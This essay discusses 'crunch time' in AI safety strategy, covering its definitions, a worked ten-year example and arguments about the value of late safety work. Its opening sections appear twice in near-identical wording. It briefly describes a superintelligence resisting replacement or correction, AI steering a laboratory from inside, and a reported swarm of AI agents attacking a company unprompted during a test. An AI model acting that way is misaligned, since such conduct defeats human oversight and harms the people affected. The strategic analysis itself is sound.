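# Crunch time as a planning concept in AI safety strategy

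## Where the idea of a final crunch time comes from

In AI safety strategy, crunch time means a short final period, before humans lose control of advanced AI, when people working to reduce AI risk expect their efforts to matter most. The phrase comes from office life, where it means the rush before a deadline. Writers on AI have applied it to periods ranging from a few months to this whole century, but most of the debate is about the shorter periods.

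### What the deadline is

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), gives growth figures that show the scale of those changes. In early prehistory, human productive capacity took about a million years to grow enough to sustain one million more people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC, after the spread of farming, the same growth took two centuries, and in the industrial economy it takes ninety minutes. Bostrom also reports estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years in hunter-gatherer societies, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial society. Another jump of that size would make the economy double about every two weeks. Bostrom doesn't put much weight on this extrapolation, but it illustrates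 how large a change the word "transformative" implies.

Defining advanced AI by its effects also avoids confusion over what terms mean. Ajeya Cotra, who used to lead grantmaking for technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave an example in an interview that the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published in February 2026. She had been on a panel whose moderator defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panellists thought AGI was more likely than not by 2030. Then eight of the ten said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra pressed them, they backed away from the definition, and some said that we more or less have AGI already.

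Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that are honest, that people can steer, and that are motivated to help. Bostrom's broader term, the control problem, refers to controlling what a superintelligence would do, through physical and institutional restraints as well as its motives. Alignment would matter even if AI progressed slowly, but AI R&D automation gives it a deadline. This is the stage at which AI systems do most or all of the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. The rapid rise in capability that might follow is called an intelligence explosion. Cotra thinks the progress one expected over the next ten, twenty or thirty years might arrive in a year or two, or even in six months. That covers only the software part of the loop. She expects automation of the hardware part, including chip production, the factories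 and the machines that build their equipment, to come later.

People disagree widely about whether any of this will happen. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, said informed opinion ranges from 0.3 percentage points of extra economic growth a year to growth of 1,000% a year or more. People at the low end point out that frontier economies have grown at about 2% a year for a century or more, with no visible bump from electrification, radio or computers. People at the high end look at ten thousand years instead of a hundred and fifty and see growth speeding up. They explain this by a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people, and they argue that AI that makes more AI would restart that loop. Cotra is closer to the high end and admits that her account of the opposing view may not be perfectly balanced. If the low end is right, there is much less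 reason to expect a short, decisive period.

The last part of the idea is the point of no return, after which people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it much. In Bostrom's preface, it arrives with the first unfriendly superintelligence, which would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences, so we would get only one chance. Other writers put the point earlier, but in every version even good safety work is nearly worthless if it is finished afterwards.

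Bostrom's distinction between two kinds of risk offers a reason to treat the danger from AI as confined to a transition, rather than lasting as long as AI exists. A state risk builds up for as long as one stays in a situation, like the risk of an asteroid strike. A step risk belongs to a transition and disappears once the transition is over. Going faster may do nothing to reduce a step risk, just as running through a minefield at double speed doesn't halve the danger. Bostrom thinks the creation of superintelligence might be a step risk if the takeoff is fast, and that the outcome would then depend on how well prepared humanity is when it happens. That preparedness includes both the progress already made on the control problem and the skill and intelligence available at the time to apply the best existing solutions and improvise whatever is missing. The idea of a final crunch time is largely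 about this improvising, whereas most research plans are about the progress made beforehand.

### Bostrom's last chapter

The phrase "crunch time" is older than the idea of a short final stretch. In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk full time, described the present as crunch time for the whole human species and compared it to the hour before a final exam.

Bostrom titled the last chapter of *Superintelligence* "Crunch time" but never used the phrase in the text, so readers have to infer his meaning from his recommendations. He begins with a colleague's joke that the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was able to do something important and didn't. The joke rests on the idea that a discovery's value is the value of having the information sooner. If somebody else was about to prove a theorem anyway, proving it first probably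 didn't help the world much, however hard it was. Having an answer slightly early is worth a lot mainly when people use it at once, or when it feeds further work that is both important and urgent.

A superintelligence would be far better than current thinkers at the fundamental questions of science and philosophy. If an intelligence explosion is coming, Bostrom therefore suggests leaving some of these questions to our "hopefully more competent successors" and working in the meantime to increase the chance that we have such successors. He calls this philosophy with a deadline. The problems to work on now are the ones whose solutions people need before the explosion, and for Bostrom the control problem is the one that can't wait. Later writers asked whether parts of alignment research could also wait, for better information or better workers, and much of the debate about crunch time is about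 applying his argument to alignment.

He wants urgent problems whose solution would also help across a wide range of scenarios, because the strategic picture is so unclear that well-meant projects may do harm. He also wants the problems to be elastic, meaning that an extra unit of effort makes a large difference. World peace would be valuable, but so many people have already worked on it that a few more would hardly matter.

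Bostrom thinks strategic analysis and capacity building pass all the tests. Strategic analysis here means looking for "crucial considerations", ideas that could show a whole plan to be misdirected. Capacity building means bringing together people and donors who take the future seriously and can redirect their resources as they learn more. It also means improving how the AI field handles unwelcome news. Bostrom imagines a project that has spent years and millions of dollars on a prototype, which is finally showing promise, when somebody discovers that a completely different approach would be a bit safer. He would much prefer a developer that could be relied on to drop its design rather than find reasons to doubt the discovery. He considers strategic analysis and capacity building urgent because early gains may compound and make later work more effective. He places technical safety research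 lower on the list and warns that some of it would also speed up AI.

*Superintelligence 29*, the closing post of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, drew some sensible objections. One reader thought preferring robust projects to those with the highest expected benefit looked like ordinary discomfort with ambiguity. The reader added that this preference might still be good advice if people tend to overrate fragile projects, but that Bostrom hadn't argued that they do.

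The same post quotes Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, who flatly denied that it was crunch time. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The problem might be hundreds of years off, and he didn't know how to work on it productively. A reader replied that overcrowding on Mars would be easy to notice, but the point at which safety work becomes tractable might not be obvious and might come too late to do anything. I think this is a good reply, but it doesn't answer Ng's complaint about tractability. That complaint comes back later in a friendlier form, as a reason to expect the best safety work to happen near the end.

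## Where the idea of a final crunch time comes from

In AI safety strategy, crunch time means a short final period, before humans lose control of advanced AI, in which people working to reduce AI risk expect their efforts to matter most. The phrase comes from office life, where it means the rush before a deadline. Writers on AI have applied it to periods ranging from a few months to this whole century, but most of the debate is about the shorter periods.

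### What the deadline is

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines that surpass human intelligence, opens with growth figures that show the scale of those changes. In early prehistory, human productive capacity took about a million years to grow enough to keep one million more people alive at subsistence level. By 5000 BC, after farming had spread, the same growth took two centuries, and in the industrial economy it takes ninety minutes. Bostrom also reports the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double: 224,000 years for hunter-gatherers, 909 years for farmers and 6.3 years for industrial society. Another jump of that size would mean an economy that doubles about every two weeks. Bostrom doesn't put much weight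 on this extrapolation, but the historical figures are enough to show how large a change "transformative" implies.

Defining the technology by its effects also avoids confusion over terms. Ajeya Cotra, who used to lead technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave an example in an interview that the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published in February 2026. She had been on a panel whose moderator defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panellists thought AGI was more likely than not by 2030, but eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra pressed them, they backed away from the definition and said that we more or less have AGI already.

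Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that are honest, that people can steer, and that are motivated to help. Bostrom writes instead about the control problem, which is how to control what a superintelligence would do, through outside restraints as well as its motives. Alignment would matter even if AI progressed slowly, but AI R&D automation gives it a deadline. This is the stage at which AI systems do most or all of the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Those better systems then do the next round of research faster, and the loop repeats. The rapid rise in capability that might follow is called an intelligence explosion. Cotra thinks that whatever progress one expected over the next ten, twenty or thirty years might arrive in a year or two, or even in six months. That covers only the software part of the loop. AI also needs chips, the factories that make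 them, and the machines that build the factories' equipment, and she expects all of that to be automated later.

People disagree wildly about whether any of this will happen. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, said informed opinion ranges from 0.3 percentage points of extra economic growth a year to growth of 1,000% a year or more. People at the low end point out that frontier economies have grown at about 2% a year for a century or more, with no visible bump from electrification, radio or computers. People at the high end look at the past ten thousand years instead of the past 150 and see growth speeding up. They explain this by a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. AI that makes more AI would restart that loop. Cotra expects faster growth and admits that her account of the opposing view may not be perfectly balanced. If the slow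 side is right, there is much less reason to expect a short, decisive period.

The point of no return is the moment after which people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it much. In Bostrom's preface, this moment comes with the first unfriendly superintelligence, because such a machine would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences, so humanity would get only one chance. Safety work finished after that moment is nearly worthless, however good it is.

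Bostrom separates two kinds of risk. A state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as one stays in a situation. A step risk belongs to a transition and disappears once the transition is over. Going faster may do nothing to reduce a step risk, just as running through a minefield at double speed doesn't halve the danger. Bostrom thinks the creation of superintelligence might be a step risk, rather than a danger that lasts for as long as AI exists, if the takeoff is fast. What matters then is how well prepared humanity is when it comes. That depends partly on how much progress people have made on the control problem by then, and partly on how much skill and intelligence is on hand to apply the best available solutions and improvise whatever is missing. The idea of a final crunch time is largely about this improvisation.

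### Bostrom's last chapter

The phrase "crunch time" is older than the idea of a short final stretch. In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk full time, said it was crunch time for the whole human species and compared the present to the hour before a final exam.

Bostrom titled the last chapter of *Superintelligence* "Crunch time" but never used the phrase in the text, so readers have to infer its meaning from his recommendations. He begins with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was able to do something important and didn't. Bostrom's point is that the value of a discovery is the value of having the information sooner than we otherwise would. If somebody else was about to prove a theorem anyway, proving it first probably didn't help the world much, no matter how hard it was. Having an answer slightly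 early is worth a lot mainly when people use it at once, or when it feeds further work that is important and urgent.

If an intelligence explosion is coming, the resulting superintelligence would be far better than current thinkers at the fundamental questions of science and philosophy. Bostrom therefore suggests leaving some of the eternal questions to our "hopefully more competent successors" and working in the meantime to raise the chance that we have such successors. This is what he means by philosophy with a deadline. The problems to work on now are those that people need solved before the explosion. He doesn't include the control problem among the questions to defer, because in his scheme it can't wait. Later writers asked whether parts of alignment research could also wait for better information or better workers, and much of the debate about crunch time applies Bostrom's argument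 to alignment itself.

Besides urgency, he looks for problems whose solution would help across a wide range of scenarios, because the strategic picture is so unclear that well-meant projects may do harm. He also wants problems that are elastic, meaning that an extra unit of effort makes a large difference. World peace would be highly desirable, but so many people have already worked on it that a few more would hardly matter.

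Bostrom thinks the activities that pass all the tests are strategic analysis and capacity building. Strategic analysis means looking for "crucial considerations", ideas that could show that a whole plan is misdirected. Capacity building means assembling people and donors who take the future seriously and can redirect their resources as they learn more. It also means improving how the AI field handles unwelcome news. Bostrom imagines a project that has spent years and millions of dollars on a prototype that is finally showing promise, when somebody discovers that a completely different approach would be a bit safer. He would much prefer a developer that reliably gave up its design to one that found reasons to doubt the discovery. He considers both activities urgent because early gains may compound and make later work more effective. He ranks technical safety research lower and warns that some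 of it would also speed up AI.

*Superintelligence 29*, the last post of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, drew some sensible objections. One reader thought that preferring robust projects to those with the highest expected benefit looked like ordinary discomfort with ambiguity. The reader added that favoring robust projects might still be good advice if people tend to overrate fragile ones, but that Bostrom hadn't argued that they do.

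The same post quotes Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, who did not think it was crunch time in any sense. Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem might be hundreds of years off, and he didn't know how to work on it productively. A reader replied that an overcrowded Mars would be easy to notice, whereas the point at which safety work becomes tractable might not be obvious and might come too late to do anything. This is a good reply about warning signs, but it does less to answer Ng's point about tractability. Some people who were very worried about AI later also argued that one can't do much from so far away, and gave this as a reason to expect the best safety work near the end.

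Bostrom doesn't say when crunch time begins. He allowed that the intelligence explosion might be many decades away, and like Yudkowsky, he ended by comparing the challenge to an exam that humanity should start preparing for. So his crunch time seems to have already begun, and it could last for decades. Most of what he recommends for it is preparation, which people who use the phrase to mean a short period would want done before crunch time starts.

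### From a century to a few months

In March 2021, Eli Tyre distinguished the two senses in *How do we prepare for final crunch time?*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers. He kept "crunch time" for this century and used "final crunch time" for a last stretch of a few months to a few years. The post starts from a claim Tyre says he sometimes hears, that most alignment work happens in the final few years or months, once developers have solved most of the hard problems of making AI capable. The reasoning behind the claim is that it is hard to know which alignment work is any good while transformative AI is far off, and that researchers will see more clearly what it will look like and understand the problem better as it gets closer.

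Tyre labels the post as brainstorming, takes this claim as given and asks what people should be doing in 2021 if it is true. He answers that they should mostly be equipping whoever will be working on the problem at the end, and his suggestions range from research methods to staying sane under pressure. Bostrom wanted early work because its benefits compound, whereas according to the claim Tyre passes on, late work is more valuable because it is better targeted. Both could be true, in which case the best timing depends on which effect is larger for the kind of work in question.

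People remembered the post but forgot the word "final", which Tyre came to regret, and "crunch time" alone became a name for the short period. The long sense also stayed in use, as in the newsletter *Crunch Time for Humanity*, which is about the whole challenge of AI. Its author describes going from believing that the great AI transition was most likely decades away to taking seriously, by early 2023, that it might be only years away. For somebody with forecasts that short, the two senses cover nearly the same period, which probably hasn't helped keep them distinct.

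By 2023 people on the forums had started to examine the idea instead of just using it. A short instalment of *Slowing AI* on crunch time notes that people often assert that time will be more valuable just before developers deploy the critical models. It asks what would have to be different near the end for that to be true, and how buying time now trades off against buying time later.

*"Endgame Safety" for AGI* uses a related term and argues that the importance of safety work in the endgame is no reason to get there sooner. The endgame is coming anyway, and bringing it forward by some number of years amounts to putting every alignment and strategy researcher into hibernation for those years and then waking them up to carry on. That is strictly worse than letting them work through those years and then do the endgame work as well. The comparison is hard to fault as long as the researchers'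 work in the meantime is worth something, and it shows that one can believe late work is the most valuable kind without wanting the late period to come sooner.

Cotra's interview gave the short sense of crunch time a specific cause. In her view, it comes when AI systems have fully or almost fully automated AI R&D and are rapidly speeding up their own development. By default, there might then be about twelve months before an uncontrollable superintelligence emerges. She says that with so little time, people should favour projects that produce results quickly over those with long lead times. The Cognitive Revolution podcast later reissued the interview as *It's Crunch Time*. By then, Cotra had moved to risk assessment at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

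But the same event that starts the countdown also supplies a lot of skilled labour. AI systems that are good at AI research could work on alignment, or on defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and funders could pay for their time much as grants now pay salaries. The claim that Tyre started from didn't depend on AI labour, because the late advantage came from human researchers knowing more about the systems in front of them. Cotra adds the prospect of many more workers, some of them perhaps better than the humans, though nobody would yet be sure whether to trust them. She also concedes that the plan needs a window of at least six months or so. If AI went from some threshold of generality to superintelligence within days or weeks, people probably wouldn't notice the window before it had closed.

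If most of the work that counts will happen in the last stretch, the planning question is what people should do before then. They could train researchers and save money for that period, or work on slow projects that nobody could finish in twelve months. They could do alignment research now if they think the late work will have to build on earlier results, or skip it if they expect better-informed people and AI systems to redo it soon. All of this assumes that the last stretch will come, that it will be long enough to use, and that somebody will recognise it in time.

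## What counts as crunch time

People who use "crunch time" for a short period mean at least four different things: the last stretch of calendar time, a cluster of decisions, a change in which kind of work is most useful, or the interval between two levels of AI capability. These often overlap, which is probably why people rarely notice when they switch between them. But in some futures they fall in different years, so someone who plans for one may be unprepared for the others.

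### Four definitions

Tyre defines crunch time as the last few months or years before the deadline, whatever happens in them. The definition is simple to state, but people can only find the start of crunch time by counting back from a deadline that nobody knows, and if the deadline moves five years later, crunch time does too.

*What's going on with 'crunch time'?*, a forum post from January 2023, instead defines crunch time as a period with an unusual concentration of important decisions about how transformative AI turns out. These decisions vary in importance and in how easy they are to influence. The post excludes past decisions, however important, because nobody can influence them any more. Ease of influence also depends on who is trying, for example on how many steps removed they are from the US president. Nobody knows how the remaining decisions are distributed over time, and the post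 stresses that there may be no such period.

The post gives no examples of these decisions, so a commenter supplied some. They include releasing a model on a particular day (as OpenAI did with ChatGPT on 30 November 2022), publishing a model's code or keeping it secret, passing laws, and shutting down an AI that behaves badly. A single engineer or a legislature might make such a decision. The commenter also counted the public's taste in AI products, as a kind of collective decision, and the choice of computer hardware, while allowing that market forces or physical practicality may determine the hardware. The range of these examples shows how loosely "decision" is defined. A hundred choices that nobody would have made differently don't amount to a crunch, so counting decisions only helps if we also have some idea of how much difference each could make.

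A footnote to the same post quotes, with approval, a definition based on what people should be doing. It defines crunch time as the period in which it is more important to optimise for direct effects than for P₂B. The term comes from *P₂B*, a post about planning, and stands for "Plan to P₂B Better". The idea is that most good plans begin with steps that make later planning better, such as learning something, getting resources or recruiting people with the same goal. A small example is glancing up from your phone as you walk through a building, so that you know where the door handle is. For people working on AI risk, crunch time is roughly the period when direct work, meaning work that is supposed to reduce the risk itself, is more important than capacity building.

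It is only roughly that choice, because *P₂B* counts taking steps in a plan towards the goal as one way of giving a planner better options. Nearly everything short of the final move could therefore qualify. The change-of-mode definition needs a clearer boundary to be workable. One possible test is whether the work would still be worth doing if nobody later built on it.

Cotra defines crunch time by capability, as the period between the automation of AI R&D and uncontrollable superintelligence. Her figure of twelve months is only a forecast of its length, and in the 80,000 Hours interview she says she would much rather the world took ten or twenty years to get through it. All of those years would count as crunch time by her definition, though hardly anyone who uses the term in its calendar sense would call them that.

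Both ends of Cotra's interval are uncertain. She usually starts it at full or nearly full automation of AI R&D, but she also describes an early part of crunch time in which AI systems are "just starting to automate a lot" of it, which could be much earlier. The end might never come, even if developers automate AI R&D. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis finds it hard to picture current AI methods killing everyone, even if developers built them into a self-improving loop that quickly reached the limit of what those methods can do. Ruthenis argues that deep learning needs far more data than people do and that what it learns is shallow, and concludes that we aren't in crunch time.

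### What crunch time is not

Crunch time is a period that ends at the point of no return. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), thinks this point might come years before anyone deploys superhuman AI, so crunch time could be over while the world still looks fairly normal. People could also reach a point of no return without a period of concentrated decisions beforehand, if their influence stayed low and level until it ended.

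Crunch time is also different from the arrival of AGI, which is defined by what AI can do and could come before, during or after the period in which people can affect the outcome. Cotra worries about AI systems that are brilliant at AI R&D and bad at everything else. Such systems would start her interval without being general, and people would have only a few months and no AI labour for work other than AI R&D.

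The claim that this whole century is pivotal compares it with other centuries. It could be true even if the important decisions were spread evenly over the hundred years. It also doesn't help someone decide whether to take a two-year training course or start a job now, which is the sort of choice the short sense of crunch time is supposed to inform.

### A ten-year example

An invented history makes the disagreements easier to see. In year 4 a market crash weakens the AI companies, and governments pass a batch of laws. In year 7 governments decide how to regulate the AI systems that companies use internally. In year 8 the laboratories decide how to train and supervise the systems that will soon do their research. AI R&D automation arrives at the start of year 9. Uncontrollable superintelligence arrives at the end of that year, and this is also the point of no return. For simplicity, all the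 decisions in the table are equally important. A decision is "open" if people working to reduce AI risk could still influence it.

Each definition needs a rule before anyone can apply it. Here, crunch time under the calendar definition is the last two years before the deadline. Under the decision definition, it is any year with at least twice the average number of open decisions. There are 50 open decisions over the ten years, an average of five a year, so a year needs at least ten to qualify. The capability definition requires only the dates of the two events.

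The change-of-mode definition is harder to apply because it compares two uses of the same hour. Suppose that an hour of direct work is worth one point for each decision open that year, and that an hour of capacity building adds the equivalent of a quarter of an hour of direct work in every later year. In year 6, direct work is worth 4 points. The later years contain 10 + 12 + 4 = 26 open decisions, so capacity building is worth a quarter of 26, or 6.5 points, and is the better use of the hour. In year 7, direct work is worth 10 points and capacity building only 4, so people should switch to direct work.

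| Year | Main events | Important decisions | Open, in government | Open, in laboratories | Definitions that count the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary progress | 4 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 2 | Ordinary progress | 4 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 3 | Ordinary progress | 5 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 4 | Market crash and new laws | 20 | 11 | 1 | Decisions, mode |
| 5 | Ordinary progress | 5 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 6 | Faster progress | 8 | 2 | 2 | None |
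| 7 | Rules on internal use of AI | 20 | 7 | 3 | Decisions, mode |
| 8 | Laboratories prepare to automate research | 30 | 3 | 9 | Calendar, decisions, mode |
| 9 | From AI R&D automation to superintelligence | 40 | 0 | 4 | Calendar, mode, capability |
| 10 | After the loss of control | 40 | 0 | 0 | None |

No year counts as crunch time on all four definitions. Crunch time in Cotra's sense is year 9 alone, but only four of that year's forty important decisions are open, so it falls well short of the decision definition. The disagreement about year 4 would probably do the most harm in practice, because a campaigner who went by the calendar might spend that year training for year 8 and miss an equally good chance.

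Year 9 counts as crunch time under the change-of-mode definition even though direct work is worth only 4 points by then, because capacity building is worth nothing without a later year in which it could be useful. The same holds for the last year before any point of no return, as long as people can still do something. So this kind of crunch time can be a period when people can achieve very little.

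The result also depends on the assumed return to capacity building. If an hour of capacity building added half an hour of direct work in each later year instead of a quarter, it would be worth 16 points in year 4, compared with 12 for direct work. Year 4 would then no longer count as crunch time, leaving only years 7 to 9. Two people who agree about everything AI will do could therefore disagree about when crunch time starts, because one thinks training programmes work better.

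The least realistic assumption is that all decisions matter equally. Suppose one open choice in year 9, such as how much AI labour a laboratory gives to safety, mattered as much as ten ordinary decisions. Year 9 would then score 13 and qualify on the decision definition, while year 7 would narrowly fail to qualify because the average would be higher. The count therefore depends on guesses about how much each decision matters, and a single guess can change which year scores highest.

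### Cases that strain the definitions

The 2023 post expresses doubt that one concept should cover both a crunch lasting a day and one lasting five years, or both a single decision by one actor and thousands of decisions by thousands of actors. In a single day nobody can train a researcher or pass a law, so direct work with existing resources is trivially the better choice. In five years people could do both, and they might sensibly spend the first year or two building capacity even though important decisions were already frequent. The switch to direct work could therefore come well after the peak in decisions had begun.

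Influence might also decline gradually as people hand over more to AI systems. Kokotajlo allows that this may have begun years ago. In that case there is no peak, and so no crunch time under the decision definition, although acting in any given year is still better than waiting until the next.

Under the change-of-mode definition, if the number of open decisions falls by the same percentage every year without end, it is either always crunch time or never. With the quarter-hour return from the example and a 10% annual decline, the decisions in all later years add up to nine times this year's number. A quarter of nine is 2.25, so capacity building beats direct work by more than two to one. The result is the same every year, so the time to switch never arrives. If the number halves every year instead, the later years add up to exactly this year's number. Capacity building then returns only 0.25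 times as much as direct work, so direct work is better every year.

*P₂B* calls the "never" case the procrastination paradox. People who never stop building capacity achieve nothing, because capacity is useful only if somebody eventually does the direct work. *P₂B* treats this as a minor problem for realistic planners, who can watch for chances to act while they build capacity. That may be true of a single person, but it is less obviously true of a field in which some organisations exist to train people, many of whom may go on to train others.

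A market crash like the one in year 4 raises a different problem, which is that there may be several separate peaks. When funding dries up and executives lose political influence, campaigners might win limits on computing power or product liability rules that had no chance a year earlier. Rules aimed at AGI in particular might become harder to pass, since a crash would make the public doubt that AGI was possible. This kind of opportunity doesn't depend on how close superintelligence is. Under the decision definition it is a crunch time of its own, so people can no longer speak of a single crunch time, and at the first peak they may not know whether there will be another.

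The same uncertainty affects the end of the period. The discussion of *AI timelines and points of no return* includes the idea of a soft point of no return, at which people could in theory still turn AI systems off but no longer have the geopolitical will to do it. One commenter objected that political will is absent now but might appear later and then disappear again, so it is hard to see why its absence should count as final. Crunch time might therefore seem to end and later resume.

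The definitions also differ on a period that only one company knows about. Cotra thinks a company far enough ahead could keep its best systems for internal use and sell weaker ones. On her definition, crunch time would then have begun for everyone, including people who learned of it only afterwards. On the decision definition, it might have begun only for the company's staff, because outsiders can't do much about decisions they don't know about.

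The 2023 post goes further and says that whether there is a concentrated period matters little if nobody is confident enough that there is one. For instance, an estimate of the chance that crunch time had begun that jumped from 5% to 65% would have very different effects from one that hovered at 48% indefinitely. But this probably understates what people can do beforehand. A reporting law from year 7 could affect what a laboratory does in secret in year 9, even if the officials who wrote it had no idea that anything was happening.

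Officials and engineers can have different peaks even when they know the same things. If each group in the table applies the doubling rule to its own column, government has its crunch in years 4 and 7 and the laboratories have theirs in year 8. According to the 2023 post, government and the laboratories could differ in this way, though individuals' peaks seem unlikely to diverge wildly. One remedy the post suggests is to use the term for one field at a time, as in crunch time for people who work on AI governance in Washington. That is more accurate, but an official and an engineer could then both say it was crunch time and mean different years.

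The decisive choices may also be in the past. Suppose it is year 5 and nobody used the opportunity in year 4. Crunch time in the calendar and capability senses is still to come, even if there is little left to do by then. On the decision definition, one peak has passed and another may or may not follow. This doesn't mean that people have passed the point of no return. Kokotajlo measures the loss of influence relative to the influence people have now, so having had more five years ago doesn't make what remains worthless.

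### When the concept helps

The 2023 post concludes that crunch time might be a useful concept if a concentrated period of decisions exists, or is likely enough. People can use it to decide when to stop improving their position and start acting. It can also summarize a lot of information, such as fifteen things that have happened and fifty more that those events make likely. In some scenarios it could help large numbers of people coordinate, which might be very important.

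No single definition suits all these uses. The right moment to stop building capacity depends on what each person is building and how soon it would be useful. Coordination works better around an event that is the same for everyone, and AI R&D automation is the best candidate among the four definitions, if people outside the laboratories can find out about it. The term works as shorthand only if speaker and listener have the same sense in mind. Somebody who hears "crunch time has started" and takes it in Cotra's sense might assume they have twelve months when the speaker meant a few years.

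The post's warnings are mostly about the shape of the distribution of decisions. The term misleads if there is no single peak, if the possible peaks are too different to plan for together, or if people remain too uncertain or divided to act on it. The post therefore recommends thinking about the whole distribution and remembering that crunch time may not happen in any sense. Research could narrow down the distribution's shape, and work on AI timelines and takeoff speed already does some of this. The post also recommends having plans ready for various high-impact events, whether or not they occur during a crunch. This seems like good advice, since a draft law ready by year 4 of the ten-year example would have been valuable even if that year didn't count as crunch time.

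The definition also affects whether the claim that work matters most in crunch time could be false. Under the decision definition, the claim is nearly true by definition, because crunch time is the period with the most to influence. It could still be false if those decisions already attract as much work as world peace, Bostrom's example of a crowded cause. Under the calendar and capability definitions, the claim needs evidence. It is false in the table, where year 9 is crunch time under both definitions but has a third as many open decisions as year 8. So anyone who says that the last months before superintelligence are the most valuable has to explain why.

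## Why time near the end is thought to be worth more

The usual explanation is that people will be able to do things in the last months that they can't do now. In *Slowing AI*, Zach Stein-Perlman lists several reasons. The models that researchers most need to study would exist by then and be powerful enough to help with the research. It would be clearer what the critical models look like and which strategies make sense. Governments and companies would have noticed the problem and be trying to act. A laboratory would also have the particular model it needs to make safe, so it could start putting in the extra time and money, or accepting the lower performance, that this requires (the "alignment tax"). Stein-Perlman concludes that time near the end is broadly more valuable, but that this depends on the goal, and that exactly how much more is unclear even for a particular goal.

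### What changes near the end

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, relies mostly on the point about models. He thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because it wasn't clear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

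Amodei's argument is a good reason to think that a month of experiments is worth more in 2026 than it was in 2023. It doesn't show that a month in 2023 was worthless, because *Slowing AI* also counts time for governments to act, for the field to train people, and for the attitudes of laboratories and officials to catch up with the facts, none of which needs a powerful model. The argument also doesn't show that the value of time keeps rising until the end. If models become worth studying once they start to deceive people and break into computers, which they already do, then the last model may not add much.

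Strategic clarity has a similar problem, because it may come when people have few options left. Learning in the last month which law would have worked doesn't help a legislature that needs a year to pass one. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argues that laws take time and AI is advancing very quickly, so companies should set standards together in the meantime. Ajeya Cotra's example, in the 80,000 Hours interview, is stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines. This has a long lead time however clever the planners are, so an early month is worth more than a late one for this kind of work.

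The claim about attention has held up well so far. In 2026, Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI down because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, unprompted, during a test. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed his call to slow down, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right. Neither Amodei nor Altman had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

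But attention also brings in more people, some of whom have opposing aims. *Slowing AI* lists crowding among the differences near the end, since more total influence will be acting on AI. Crowding reduces the value of adding a person, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the value of adding a month. Suppose every doubling of total safety work reduces risk by the same amount. Adding one researcher to 500 increases the work by 0.2%, while adding one to 5,000 increases it by only 0.02%. Adding a month to the end of a twelve-month window increases it by about 8% in both cases, because every researcher works the extra month. So someone who wants to help near the end might do more good by gaining time for the field than by joining it.

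Events may also move much faster near the end. Cotra thinks ten years of ordinary AI progress might happen in one year. At that rate, a one-month pause would hold back ten months of ordinary progress, but a parliament would still get only one month to deliberate. Institutions that can't speed up gain no more from a late month than from an early one, but they lose more without the pause because more happens while they deliberate.

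Stein-Perlman notes that many of these differences depend on whether people realise that the end is near. A government that expects twenty more years has no reason to hurry. A laboratory that mistakes its critical model for a routine upgrade will spend only the usual amount on making it safe. Better models to study still help when nobody knows when the end will come, but only the people who have access to them.

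### When safety costs the most

The alignment tax, or safety tax, may change a lot as AI improves. It could plausibly peak around mild to moderate superintelligence, when AI systems are clearly better than people but still far from the limits of the technology.

Before that, AI systems about as smart as humans have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build a power base of their own, because running a leading AI laboratory in secret would take enormous computing power and something like a large organisation. They could try to steer a real laboratory from inside, but its staff could watch for this and would have more hard power.

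Making strong superintelligence safe might also take fairly few extra resources, if people get that far. By then researchers, most of them probably AI systems, would have had a lot of practice and worked out much of the general theory. They might know how to build minds that think safely by design and need little supervision. People would also understand the danger better, so rivals could more easily agree to commit whatever extra resources safety still required.

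Automation could be most uneven in the middle period, when AI is already dangerous and safety theory isn't finished. Until AI is superhuman, people automate each field at human speed, so no field gets very far ahead of the others. Strongly superintelligent AI could automate nearly everything, and progress in each field would mostly depend on how much computing power people gave it. In between, AI might be superhuman at improving AI but much worse at making it safe. The imbalance could go the other way, but capability research is easier to automate because it has clearer measures of success. Good safety work may also need a kind of philosophical judgement that capability research doesn't.

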